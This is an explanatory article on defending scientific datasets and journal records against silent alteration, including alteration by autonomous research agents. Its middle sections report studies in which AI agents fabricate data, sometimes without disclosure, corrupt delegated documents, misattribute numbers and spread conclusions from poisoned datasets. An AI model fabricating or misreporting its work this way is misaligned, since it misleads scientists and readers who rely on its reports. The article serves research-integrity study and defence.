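# Defending scientific datasets and the published record against tampering by autonomous agents

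## What tampering is, and the route from measurement to publication

Tampering with scientific data means changing an existing record so that it no longer matches what someone measured or published. The record may be a file from an instrument, a table in a public archive or the text of a paper. Nearly all such records are now digital, and anyone with write access (permission to save changes) can replace a value in a digital file without leaving any mark of the old one. A silent change is one that leaves no notice or log entry for readers.

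Until recently, only people and the programs they wrote had write access. Now research agents have it too. These are AI systems that carry out research steps by themselves, such as finding, editing and analysing data. An agent that cleans up a dataset often works under a scientist's own account and can overwrite any file the scientist can.

### From the instrument to the index

Suppose a laboratory tests river water for a pesticide. Its liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and draws a peak for each, measures the concentration at 4.2 micrograms per litre. The instrument's software writes the signal to a raw file, which the operator and the computer's administrator can usually edit. Even if nobody edits the file, the operator can change the result by moving the baseline, because the concentration depends on the area between the baseline and the peak.

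For this step, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug manufacturers, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), recommends giving administrator rights to someone independent of the people responsible for the record's content. It objects to shared logins because nobody can then tie a change to one person. It also describes the audit trail, a time-stamped log from which a reviewer can reconstruct who created, modified or deleted what. The guidance doesn't cover a university group testing river water, which may have none of these controls.

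An analyst then creates the processed table by exporting the concentrations, converting units, dropping failed runs and merging the results with site names and dates. Everyone with access to the shared folder can edit this table, and so can any script or agent they run. Reprocessing is legitimate, but it can hide earlier values, which is why the FDA tells manufacturers to keep every reprocessed result, not just the last.

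The laboratory then deposits the table in a repository, which gives it a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent identifier for citation. Zenodo, a general repository that CERN operates, is a typical destination. Depositors can add, remove or modify files for one month after publication (help page *Manage files*). After that, Zenodo allows changes only in justified cases, such as exposed personal data, and only through its support staff. The depositing account can edit metadata, such as the title and authors, at any time (support page *Can I edit records after they have been published?*). For a real revision, Zenodo recommends a new version, which is a separate record with its own identifier (*Manage versions*). Zenodo presents this as a guarantee that the files behind a cited version did not change. The guarantee is weaker for a version that someone cites in its first weeks, because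 the depositor can still change the files.

After the authors write "4.2" into a manuscript, editors and typesetters handle the text, and the publisher posts the version of record, the copy it treats as final and citable. The publisher then controls write access. Publishers typically leave the original alone and explain an important change in a separate correction or retraction notice, as Crossref's *Registering updates* describes. This is a custom, and it does not technically prevent a publisher from editing the page directly.

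Crossref is the non-profit organisation with which publishers register their DOIs, along with titles, authors and reference lists. It does not correct these details itself. Crossref's *About the Metadata quality improvements category* states that publishers are responsible for their accuracy. When a publisher updates an article's bibliographic details, Crossref overwrites the old ones and blanks any field the publisher left out. Publishers may do this as often as they need. Citation indexes, which record who cites whom, use this kind of metadata and store it in databases that their operators can edit. None of these systems guarantees that the pesticide reading is correct. A speaker in Crossref's *Building trust through metadata* stressed that a DOI shows that an item exists but indicates nothing about its quality.

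Reuse is the last step and the hardest to oversee, because every download makes a copy that the new holder can edit and republish. *Repositories as the Foundation for a Verifiable Research Ecosystem* (Shearer and Furcila, Science Integrity Alliance) reports that two clinical datasets without verifiable provenance (a record of where data came from and what people did to them) were used for 125 published prediction models. Reuse also includes training AI models. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) warns that altered historical weather data could bias a model's climate projections.

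### Tampering, fabrication and honest error

Suppose the public table gives 2.4 micrograms. If the instrument gave 4.2 and someone edited the value to make the river look cleaner, that is tampering. If nobody ran the sample and someone typed in a plausible number, that is fabrication. If the instrument gave 4.2 and a technician swapped the digits while copying them, that is honest error. A reader cannot tell from the table alone which of these happened.

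*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses "tampering" only for deliberate alteration and lists human error and software error as separate kinds of corruption. That distinction works for human intruders, but an AI agent's intent is hard to establish, if the word applies at all. It is therefore more practical to check first whether the record still matches the measurement, and to investigate motive separately.

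The US misconduct rule for research with federal health funding (Federal Register, 2024) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Its definition of falsification is broader than tampering, because it includes manipulating equipment before any record exists and omitting results. Honest error is not misconduct. Allegations under the rule are made against individuals, so it does not apply to the agent itself. However, the rule counts indifference to a known risk of fabrication as recklessness. Under that wording, a scientist who keeps using an agent after seeing it invent numbers could plausibly be reckless.

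Institutions that follow *Honest Error* (2025), guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity, check whether a mistake is isolated or part of a pattern. They can also check whether most of the errors moved the data toward the hypothesis. This second check is useful for agents' edits too, because careless edits should move the data in no consistent direction, while edits that serve a result should mostly move the data toward it.

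Agent-written papers have added a case that none of these terms quite fits. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by research agents. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In the river example, 2.4 would be a real reading from another site. The obvious automated test is to search the files for the number, but this missed 87% to 95% of the misattributed values.

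### Integrity, authenticity and truth

Integrity is the property that a record has not changed since a stated moment. NIST, the US standards institute, defines that moment in its glossary entry *data integrity* as when the data were created, transmitted or stored, and counts only unauthorised alteration as a breach. Archivists call a record authentic when nobody has improperly altered it and it is also what it purports to be. Truth is a separate property. A record of 4.2 micrograms per litre in a river is true only if the river actually held that concentration.

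Shirey distinguishes the constancy of data values from the accuracy of the information they represent, whereas the FDA uses "data integrity" to cover completeness, consistency and accuracy together. A drug inspector and a security engineer can therefore disagree about whether the same file has integrity, and both be right by their own definitions.

The narrower sense is more useful here because a record can easily have one of these properties without the others. If the chromatograph's calibration is off by a third, its raw file can be intact and authentic but false. A fabricated table will pass every fixity check, which recomputes a file's checksum or hash and compares it with the value stored earlier. If a curator corrects 2.4 back to 4.2 without telling anyone, the record becomes more accurate but fails the check.

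Two questions recur throughout this subject: whether the record has changed since someone stored it, and whether it was true when they stored it. A conclusive answer to one does not settle the other.

### Three sources of agent-made change

An agent may change data because a person directs it to, because the change helps it finish a task, or because it makes a mistake. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly divide AI harms in general into misuse by a user, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend) and mistakes. They set apart a fourth group, structural risks, in which no single party is at fault. They separate these groups because the remedies differ. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to do much to reduce mistakes. To guard against misalignment,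 they would treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it. They also accept that many real cases will combine these categories.

A person who wants a false result can have an AI tool alter a dataset, then leave other people's agents to spread the result. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether agents would do this. The researchers made poisoned datasets, which were copies of real ones altered to support a false conclusion, and placed them in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then gave three commercial agents honest research questions that mentioned no dataset. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's write-up included the false conclusion with no warning or caveat. Agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs. The agents misjudged which copy to trust, and a fixity check on the authentic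 dataset would not have caught this because that dataset was never altered.

Agents can fabricate data even when nobody wants a false result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that they could not honestly complete, so the right response was to stop and explain why. Where the data were missing, all seven models generated synthetic data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. One received a sensor file with column headings and no rows, reported 2,400 rows, and then issued a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file. When the researchers removed the pressure to finish from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. The wording of a request thus seems to affect whether models disclose fabrication more than whether they fabricate. Because the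 tasks were designed as traps, the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents invent data in ordinary work.

Models can corrupt data by mistake, without any pressure to do so. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography. Each edit came with its inverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect editor would return the original. After 20 such steps, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. The errors were sparse but severe, so spot checks could miss serious damage. Nearly all the models handled Python code without loss. The tests used models from the spring of 2026 with at most basic tools, so the figures may not apply to newer models or other set-ups. Whatever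 the exact figure, a processed table that passes through many automated edits is at risk.

### How often a flag is right

Tests for false data make errors, and how far to trust their results depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of false records that a test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine records that it flags. The base rate is the share of all records that are false.

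Take 1,000 datasets of which 2% are false, and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Twenty datasets are false, and the test flags 16 of them. The other 980 are honest, and it flags 49 of those. That makes 65 flags, of which 16 are right, or about one in four. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.25$$

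The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 20% of the datasets in a collection are false, four in five flags from the same test are correct. If only 0.2% are false, about one in 32 is correct. A test that performs well on a batch of suspect papers can therefore produce mostly false accusations when someone runs it across a whole repository.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates, it will flag about 13 false datasets and 2 or 3 genuine ones among the 65 already flagged, so roughly 84% of the double flags are right. But requiring both flags means that more false datasets are missed, 7 of the 20.

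A failure to confirm a number is even weaker evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that traces numbers in agent-written papers to the runs that produced them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of 85 certifications. But they also judged that 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another were traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have rejected more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. Even a correctly certified number can come from a badly done experiment.

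The main defences divide between the two questions as follows.

| Defence | Has the record changed since storage? | Was it true at storage? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Yes, if the earlier hash is out of reach of whoever changed the file | No |
| Independent copies | Yes, by comparison, and an intact copy allows repair | No: every copy of a false original is false |
| Provenance records | Partly: they show who changed what, if the log itself is intact | Partly: they can tie a value to an instrument, which may still be wrong |
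| Forensic statistics (tests for number patterns that honest measurement rarely produces) | Only if the change left an odd pattern | Partly, with the error rates described above |
| Replication | No | The most direct check, though on the finding more than on any single record |

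## How repositories and journals can be changed without notice

Most research repositories keep the old copy of a file when someone uploads a new one. They differ in which edits they count as a new version and in how much of the history they show readers. They have no common rule to follow. In its collection of versioning practices, the Research Data Alliance, an international body for data sharing, repeats an admission by W3C, the web standards organisation, that people do not agree on when a changed dataset becomes a different one.

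### What a version history shows

*What is DOI versioning?* explains that Zenodo registers a DOI for each version of a record and another for all the versions together. The shared DOI leads to the newest version, so a reader who follows it from a paper may download data the paper did not use. Citing the specific version's DOI avoids this once the first month, during which its files can still be edited, is over.

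According to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025), depositors can now delete a whole record within 30 days without asking the support staff; after that, they have to give a reason. A deletion leaves a "tombstone", a placeholder page that keeps citations working. *Manage files* mentions no such marker for a replaced file. Guglielmetto-Chaleard (2026), in *Latest platform improvements and updates*, announced that depositors who edit files will see how many days they have left. Readers can work that out from the publication date, and anyone who downloaded a file in its first month would do well to download it again later and compare the two.

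Metadata edits are harder to guard against, because Zenodo allows them indefinitely, even on old versions (steps in *Manage versions*). If the description of the river table gives the unit as micrograms per litre and the depositor changes it to nanograms per litre, every stated concentration falls a thousandfold, but the file and its hash stay the same.

Figshare, another general repository, creates a new version when a depositor changes the title, authors, licence or files. Figshare's *How versioning works* does not list the description, so the unit could presumably be changed there too without creating a new version. The rule covers edits made through Figshare's programming interface as well as its website, so an AI agent that replaces a file triggers a new version, as a person would. Dataverse, open-source software that many universities run, is stricter. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's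 *Versioning* describes a set-up in which even fixing a typo in the metadata raises the second digit of the version number.

The Open Science Framework (OSF) hosts whole research projects and keeps every version of the files researchers upload to it. But many projects also link to outside storage services, and *File Revisions and Version Control (OSF Projects)* warns that some of these keep only a limited number of old versions. Dryad's curators check each new version before its release, and readers can still download earlier ones. Readers rely on the depositor to explain what changed, and Dryad (2024) asks depositors to list the modifications in the README file.

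A repository can also keep a history that readers cannot see. The Stanford Digital Repository has always preserved every change to an item, but Stanford's *Versioning* explains that until August 2024 the public could open only the latest version. InvenioRDM, the software behind Zenodo, stores the time of each version and the user who made it. InvenioRDM's *Files and versioning* notes that a repository manager can turn file versioning off to save space. The recorded user is also only an account, so if a research agent works under a scientist's login, its changes will be recorded under the scientist's name.

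GenBank, the public archive of DNA sequences at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), has one of the clearest versioning rules. Each record has an accession number and a version, such as CP004440.1, and only a change to the sequence raises the version, according to NCBI's *Sequence Identifiers*. In NCBI's example, an update to CP004440 in April 2015 didn't change the sequence, so the record stayed at version 1, and a new sequence in March 2016 made it version 2. A paper that cites CP004440.1 therefore identifies the exact sequence but not the exact annotation, such as where the genes are. Readers have to check the revision history, where NCBI keeps the older copies, to find annotation edits. The Protein Data Bank, which holds three-dimensional structures of proteins, raises a record's major version number for new atomic coordinates and its minor version number for lesser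 edits.

### Relabelled columns in US health data

A change log helps only if the people making the changes fill it in. US federal agencies often both produce health datasets and run the websites that publish them, so there may be no outside curator to make them log a change.

Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, published in The Lancet, compared 232 of these datasets with older archived copies. They searched the catalogues that federal agencies keep by law and took every dataset from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes the remaining steps. The researchers dropped duplicates and datasets that the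 agencies refresh at least monthly. They found an earlier copy of each remaining dataset, usually in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and used a word processor's comparison function to mark every difference in wording. Then they checked whether the agency had recorded the edit in the dataset's public change log.

*July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025) quotes an assessment that judged 114 of 232 datasets (49%) to be substantially altered. In 106 of the 114, "gender" had been changed to "sex". The edits affected how the data were classified, for example in column headers, in 89 datasets and only descriptions and tags in the other 25. Only 15 of the 114 had a log entry or any other sign of the change.

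One of the altered files covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022 and left it unchanged until 5 March 2025, when someone renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same change in the title and description. The modification date changed too, but the change log was still empty on 1 May.

A few of the edits did not involve the words "gender" and "sex". The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* reports that "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors" in four datasets. The changes also became more frequent, with 4% made in late January and 72% in March. The agencies did not explain the edits, but the timing fits a presidential directive of 20 January to use "sex" instead of "gender".

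The 49% comes from a sample of only those datasets that agencies had marked as modified during those nine weeks, so it does not estimate the share of all federal data that changed. Many datasets had no archived copy to compare, and the researchers decided by hand which edits were substantial. They would also have missed any edit that did not change the modification date.

Freilich and Kesselheim compared words and did not recheck the numbers, so they established that labels changed but not whether any values did. Galvin's *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* also reported that this was unclear. A separate review, KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data*, found that by August 2025 the administration had also deleted whole variables from some datasets, mostly on race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity.

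Analysts rely on a column's label to know what respondents were asked. Suppose a survey asked people for their gender, and a transgender woman answered "female". If the column heading now reads "sex", an analyst studying a biological risk will take her answer as her biological sex. Few people would answer the two questions differently, so the change will hardly affect a national average, but it does much more damage to research on transgender health, which depends on those few people. It also makes trends harder to interpret. Without a log entry explaining the change, someone comparing the 2022 copy, which has "gender", with the 2025 copy, which has "sex", cannot tell whether the agency asked a new question, recoded the old answers or only changed the heading.

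In about a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the agency had been using both words for the same data. Those edits may well have been improvements, but without a log, a reader can't tell them from the edits that made a heading wrong.

Agencies have also changed what data they will collect. Mother Jones' *Trump's Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) reports that executive orders have affected more than 500 federal databases, nearly three quarters of them through the "gender ideology" order. In most cases, agencies removed gender identity options from survey forms. The Movement Advancement Project, an advocacy group that tracks these revisions, found that 83% went through a "non-substantive" review, which agencies normally use for technical changes and which skips public comment. These revisions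 break the data series, but they are not tampering, since old answers can stay as they were.

### Gene names that turned into dates

Labels can also change by accident. Without warning, Microsoft Excel converts the gene symbols SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar, and turns some laboratory identifiers, such as 2310009E13, into numbers in scientific notation. Researchers described the problem in 2004, but gene names converted by Excel kept appearing in published files for at least 18 years.

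Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, used scripts to search for gene names that Excel had converted to dates or numbers. They searched 35,175 Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name, and the researchers opened the files to confirm each case. They also screened the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public repository for gene activity data, where 228 of 574 files with gene lists (39.7%) had the same error.

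Readers can often recover the correct gene name from another column that holds an accession number or the gene's position, but 166 of the 987 affected files in the journals had no such column. Some conversions are also ambiguous, because MARC1 and MARCH1 can both become a date in March.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked open-access genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. This is higher than the 2016 paper's figure, but it does not mean that the problem had grown, because they sampled many more journals and their script also caught names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal code for dates. Within their sample, the share stayed between 28% and 33% every year, even after the 2016 paper drew wide attention.

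They also found new kinds of error. Excel had apparently turned AGO2 into Aug-02 on computers set to languages such as Spanish or Italian, and TAMM41 into Jan-41 in Finnish, where January is *tammikuu*. By then the committee that names human genes had begun renaming the most vulnerable ones, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. The new names did not end the problem at once. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a repair tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols that a group of journals published in June 2022. The sample is small, and the figure is for files rather than papers.

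Journals could easily have detected the gene names that had turned into dates, but they did not check. Only 34 of the 3,470 papers that the 2021 script flagged were false alarms, and an editor without a script can sort the column and see the dates collect at one end. As some people argue, the errors probably rarely affect a single paper's conclusions, since a few lost names among thousands seldom matter. They are more likely to affect an analysis that pools hundreds of published lists, because the same gene families go missing from list after list.

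Version history would not have caught this either, because Excel changed the names before the authors uploaded the files to journals and repositories.

### Stealth corrections in journals

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. He reported them on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and one of the paper's authors replied that they were checking the original data. Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* recounts that when Aquarius looked again a month later, he found a different figure in the paper, with no note of the change. The journal, *Neuroscience Letters*, published a correction in July, after Aquarius complained to its publisher, Elsevier.

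In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (2024), Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues define a stealth correction as at least one change to an article after publication without a correction note or any other indication. They gathered cases that they or other volunteer investigators had already spotted, searched PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum", and found 131 affected articles from between 2005 and 2024. In 92 of them, the change was to figures, data or text, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* (2025). The rest had changes to authorship, to ethics or conflict-of-interest statements, or to the record of who edited the paper and when.

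These figures can't be used to calculate a rate, because a reader can notice a change only by having kept or remembered the earlier version, and most papers have no such reader. Publishers put out more than seven million articles in 2025, according to *Beyond Retractions* (2026), which takes the count from the Dimensions database. Also, 76 of the 131 cases come from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*. The study shows that several kinds of publishers change papers without notice and that some of the changes were serious, but it cannot show whether the practice is common.

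After Aquarius and the others drew attention to the papers, journals restored 17 to their original version, retracted 11, issued expressions of concern for nine and published official corrections for five. At least 89 had none of these outcomes. Some journals had also quietly removed phrases that authors had left in from ChatGPT, according to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse and one of the study's authors. Such edits can remove the only sign a reader has that nobody checked the text properly.

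Two publishers replied through Retraction Watch. MDPI broadly agreed with the criticism and pointed to a new "minor correction" category for announcing non-scientific changes. It did not agree that removing an article from a special issue (a themed collection, often with a guest editor) needs a public notice, since the article itself stays the same. Elsevier's spokesperson said, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice".

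*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, added 32 articles to the earlier count, for a total of 163. In three of them, Elsevier had replaced an image without a notice. It retracted all three, but only four to twelve months after readers reported the changes, and until then nothing on the page would have warned other readers.

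MDPI accounts for 19 of the new cases. In 16 of them, it moved an article from a special issue to an ordinary section, and the special issue's editor had co-written the article. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index whose listing matters a great deal to such journals, can drop a journal if a special issue's editor co-wrote more than 25% of its articles. Aquarius and colleagues conclude that the moves retroactively lowered that share. A paper's place in a special issue is evidence of who handled it, and a silent move removes that evidence even though, as MDPI rightly says, the text did not change. The researchers have found no recent cases of this kind at MDPI and think the new correction process may have ended them.

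The Association for Computing Machinery, a society that publishes conference papers, removed references from three introductions by a conference chair and heavily rewrote the text of one. It had also published notices that the conference's peer review was compromised and that people should not cite the papers. The edits probably served a good purpose, since they deleted citations to unreliable work, but readers of the introductions could not tell that the text had changed.

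Some silent fixes are harmless. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, called the removal of figures and authors very troubling, but she once had a journal quietly add her missing middle initial and thinks that was fine. Tom Heyman, a methodologist at Leiden University, noticed that public correction notices regularly describe minor changes that leave the conclusions intact, while many silent changes altered content in ways that looked important. This may be partly because investigators are more likely to report a swapped figure than an added initial.

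### References that exist only in the metadata

A citation count can be wrong even if no article has been altered. Databases such as Dimensions count citations from the reference lists that publishers send to Crossref. Since Crossref does not check these lists against the papers, a publisher can add references that do not appear in a paper, so its readers will not see them.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (*Sneaked references*, 2023) discovered the practice through a Hindawi journal article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar showed no citations. Most of the citing papers came from three journals of an Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy, and those the researchers checked did not mention the article.

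They then compared the number of references on each paper's web page with the number at Crossref, for 3,506 articles in those journals. Crossref had more references for 230 of the articles, with 5,978 extra in total, or 9% of the 65,836 that the publisher had registered. This count is a minimum, because replacing a real reference with a false one does not change the total. One article listed seven references, but Crossref had 47 for it. Dimensions showed 13 for the same article, none of which were among the original seven.

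Some of the extra citations came from carelessness. For example, the publisher had registered one paper's list of 27 references four times. But carelessness does not explain why two researchers gained 3,103 and 1,564 of the extra citations. Missing references were far more common than extra ones. At least 24,712 of the 60,635 references in the papers (41%) never reached Dimensions. Citation counts for these journals were therefore unreliable in both directions, and ordinary data loss distorted them more than any manipulation did.

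*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) describes a second, larger case, with 80,205 sneaked references in the Crossref records of 2,782 papers from one journal, the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. All of them cited the journal itself. They first appeared in March 2024, one per paper, and by that autumn some papers had 71. A single article received 6,059. The databases Dimensions and OpenAlex credited it with about 1,700 and 1,800 citations, so their processing had filtered out many of the false references but not all.

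To find sneaked references, the researchers searched the text of each paper for every reference in its Crossref record, and counted a reference as sneaked if they found nothing similar. They cross-checked this with a method that looks for extra entries after the paper's last genuine reference. The two methods gave different results for 7% of the papers, but their totals differed by less than 1%.

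Even so, Besançon and colleagues could not establish intent. They write that it is hard to find definitive evidence to distinguish manipulation from a malfunction in registration, and they see no reason to blame the authors who benefited. Another journal, on laser dentistry, sent Crossref the same list of 155 references for every article, overwriting only the first few entries with the real ones. The researchers attribute this to a genuine error.

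Nobody knows how many other journals have the problem. The researchers ran the simple count on 47 million articles published since 2000 and found 4.2 million with clearly fewer references in the PDF than in Crossref. Most of these are probably false positives, because the software that reads reference lists from PDFs often skips entries, and some papers keep references in separate supplements. The researchers concluded that the search was not effective.

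Crossref asked Technoscience Academy to fix its records, and the publisher removed the false references. The corrected metadata overwrote the old, so evidence of the false references now survives mainly in copies others had already made.

### What the rules on corrections cover

Two sets of voluntary guidance shape how journals mark changes. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers, advises that a retraction notice should be free to read, link to the article, and state who is retracting it and why. In 2024 NISO, a US standards body for publishing and libraries, issued a recommended practice called Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC). It describes how publishers should label affected articles and pass the label on in their metadata, so that databases listing an article also show its status.

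These rules work best for the most drastic decisions. CREC does not cover ordinary corrections, and neither document requires a publisher to keep a public log of each edit to an article's page. A replaced figure leaves a trace only if the publisher decides it calls for a notice. Publishers have even more discretion over metadata edits and moves between special issues. Aquarius and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on when to issue a correction.

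Some publishers promise more. Oxford University Press' *Changes to published articles* commits it to a separate notice for any change to a published article. Yet the 2026 list of stealth corrections includes one of its articles, whose author information was changed without a notice. As long as the publishing system lets staff edit without a notice, a policy like this depends on all of them following it every time.

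An author or editor who finds a mistake might also prefer to fix it quietly, partly because of the ways journals handle corrections. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that a journal can offer little between a brief erratum, which later readers may miss, and a retraction, which can ruin a career. Software developers, by contrast, release a patch with a note of what it fixes, and nobody thinks less of them. The argument is slightly overstated, because some preprint servers and a few journals publish numbered versions, but it describes most journals well.

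Formal notices also take up staff time. Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to correct 1,000 papers, add author proof step* reports that PLOS ONE built up a backlog of about 1,000 papers after giving minor corrections low priority for two years. Most of the errors were in names, affiliations, references and funding statements. They stayed in the published papers during that time because the journal would not fix them without a notice and had no staff free to write one.

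Aquarius and colleagues propose that publishers' systems automatically and publicly log every change, however small. Rohrer also wants a complete version history, with clear guidelines on which changes need to be brought to readers' attention. The two proposals could be combined, since an automatic log would add little work per edit and editors could reserve formal notices for changes that affect what a paper reports.

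## How data can be altered between the instrument and the archive

An archive's version history does not record changes made before the data reach the archive, such as Excel's conversion of gene names to dates. A hash cannot detect these changes either unless someone computed it before they occurred. If a pesticide reading changes from 4.2 to 2.4 before the laboratory deposits its table, the archive will hash the file with the wrong number, and every later fixity check will pass.

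A laboratory can compute the first hash earlier, ideally inside the instrument. It can also record the same measurement in several places and check whether the records agree.

### Where a reading can change

A chromatograph's software converts the area of a peak into a concentration by dividing it by a slope stored in a calibration file. With an area of 840 units and a slope of 200 units per microgram per litre, the concentration is 4.2 micrograms per litre. If someone changes the slope to 350, the software reports 2.4. The raw file stays the same, so its hash still matches. All the other results in the run fall by the same 43%, so their relative scatter doesn't change. A check sample of known concentration would expose the change, because a true 5.0 would now read 2.9, unless the person who changed the slope can also edit the check's result.

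A change to the instrument's software can do more damage, because that software writes the raw file. In April 2023 the FDA warned of a flaw in some Illumina DNA sequencers that could have let an intruder alter settings, software or data on the instrument. The sequencer could have given incorrect results or none. The FDA knew of no attacks at the time.

An instrument's control computer is usually an ordinary PC that holds the raw files until someone copies them elsewhere. Its administrator can edit these files and reset the clock that dates them. A checksum catches accidental damage during copying, but if it travels with the file, someone who controls the connection can replace both.

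Data is easiest to alter in the processing scripts, many of which research agents now write. A line that drops readings above a limit, perhaps meant to remove instrument faults, could also delete genuine high readings from a river sensor. If the laboratory has kept the raw files and each version of the script, someone else can rerun the analysis and find the missing readings, but this is impossible if the agent saved its output over the raw files.

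### Altered CT scans

Experts may not notice that data has been altered, even when they examine it closely. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CT-GAN* with CT scans, three-dimensional X-ray images that travel over a hospital's network from the scanner to a server and then to a radiologist. To add or remove lung tumours in the scans, they trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one makes fakes and the other tries to spot them.

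Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were fake. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The other 20 were unaltered, and half of those showed cancer. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged the patient healthy in 94% of those with tumours removed. They diagnosed nearly all the unaltered scans correctly.

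The researchers then explained the manipulation to the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. These rates are rough, since there were only five scans of each kind. The paper also reports rates of 70% and 90%, which are apparently higher because they include cancer-screening software that the fakes fooled every time.

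The quality of the fakes affected how easily radiologists spotted them. When the researchers pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, so there is little reason to expect radiologists to do better by eye today.

In a security test, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on the internal network of a working hospital, which did not encrypt them. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that hospitals using its software left encryption off because it was "not common practice".

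Later research has looked for software that can detect the fakes. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), for example, compared several machine-learning methods. A detector trained on one generator's fakes may miss another's, so a high score on known fakes is limited evidence that it will catch new ones. Methods developed for photographs do not transfer easily to medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. Without modification, it failed on their scans because a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray views, which changes the noise.

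### LIGO's secret test signal

LIGO, a pair of observatories in Washington State and Louisiana, has the best-documented defence against false data at the instrument. Each observatory splits a laser beam between two long arms and measures the tiny differences in their lengths caused by a passing gravitational wave (a ripple in space). Like the chromatograph's check sample, LIGO's test uses a known input: staff regularly push a mirror by a set amount to imitate a wave, then check that the analysis finds it. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a test of the whole chain, including the calibration.

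In 2009 LIGO and its European partner Virgo authorised a team of about five people to secretly add fake signals to the data. The team would leave traces in certain data channels, and everyone else promised not to look there. Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, by two LIGO scientists, describes an alert on 16 September 2010. After about half an hour of discussion, nine people on a conference call agreed that the signal seemed valid and directed robotic telescopes to search for its source.

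According to LIGO's own account, over the following months the scientists calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they found no fault in the instruments to explain it. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, the laboratory's director opened an envelope in front of about 300 colleagues and revealed that the signal was fake.

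The team that secretly injected the simulated signal used an outdated model of the wave and reversed a sign at one detector. As a result, the analysts mistook a simulated neutron star and black hole for two black holes and placed them in the wrong part of the sky. Nobody recognised these errors as signs of a fake. The signal passed six months of examination by hundreds of specialists because they had agreed to ignore the channels that recorded what the team did to the instrument.

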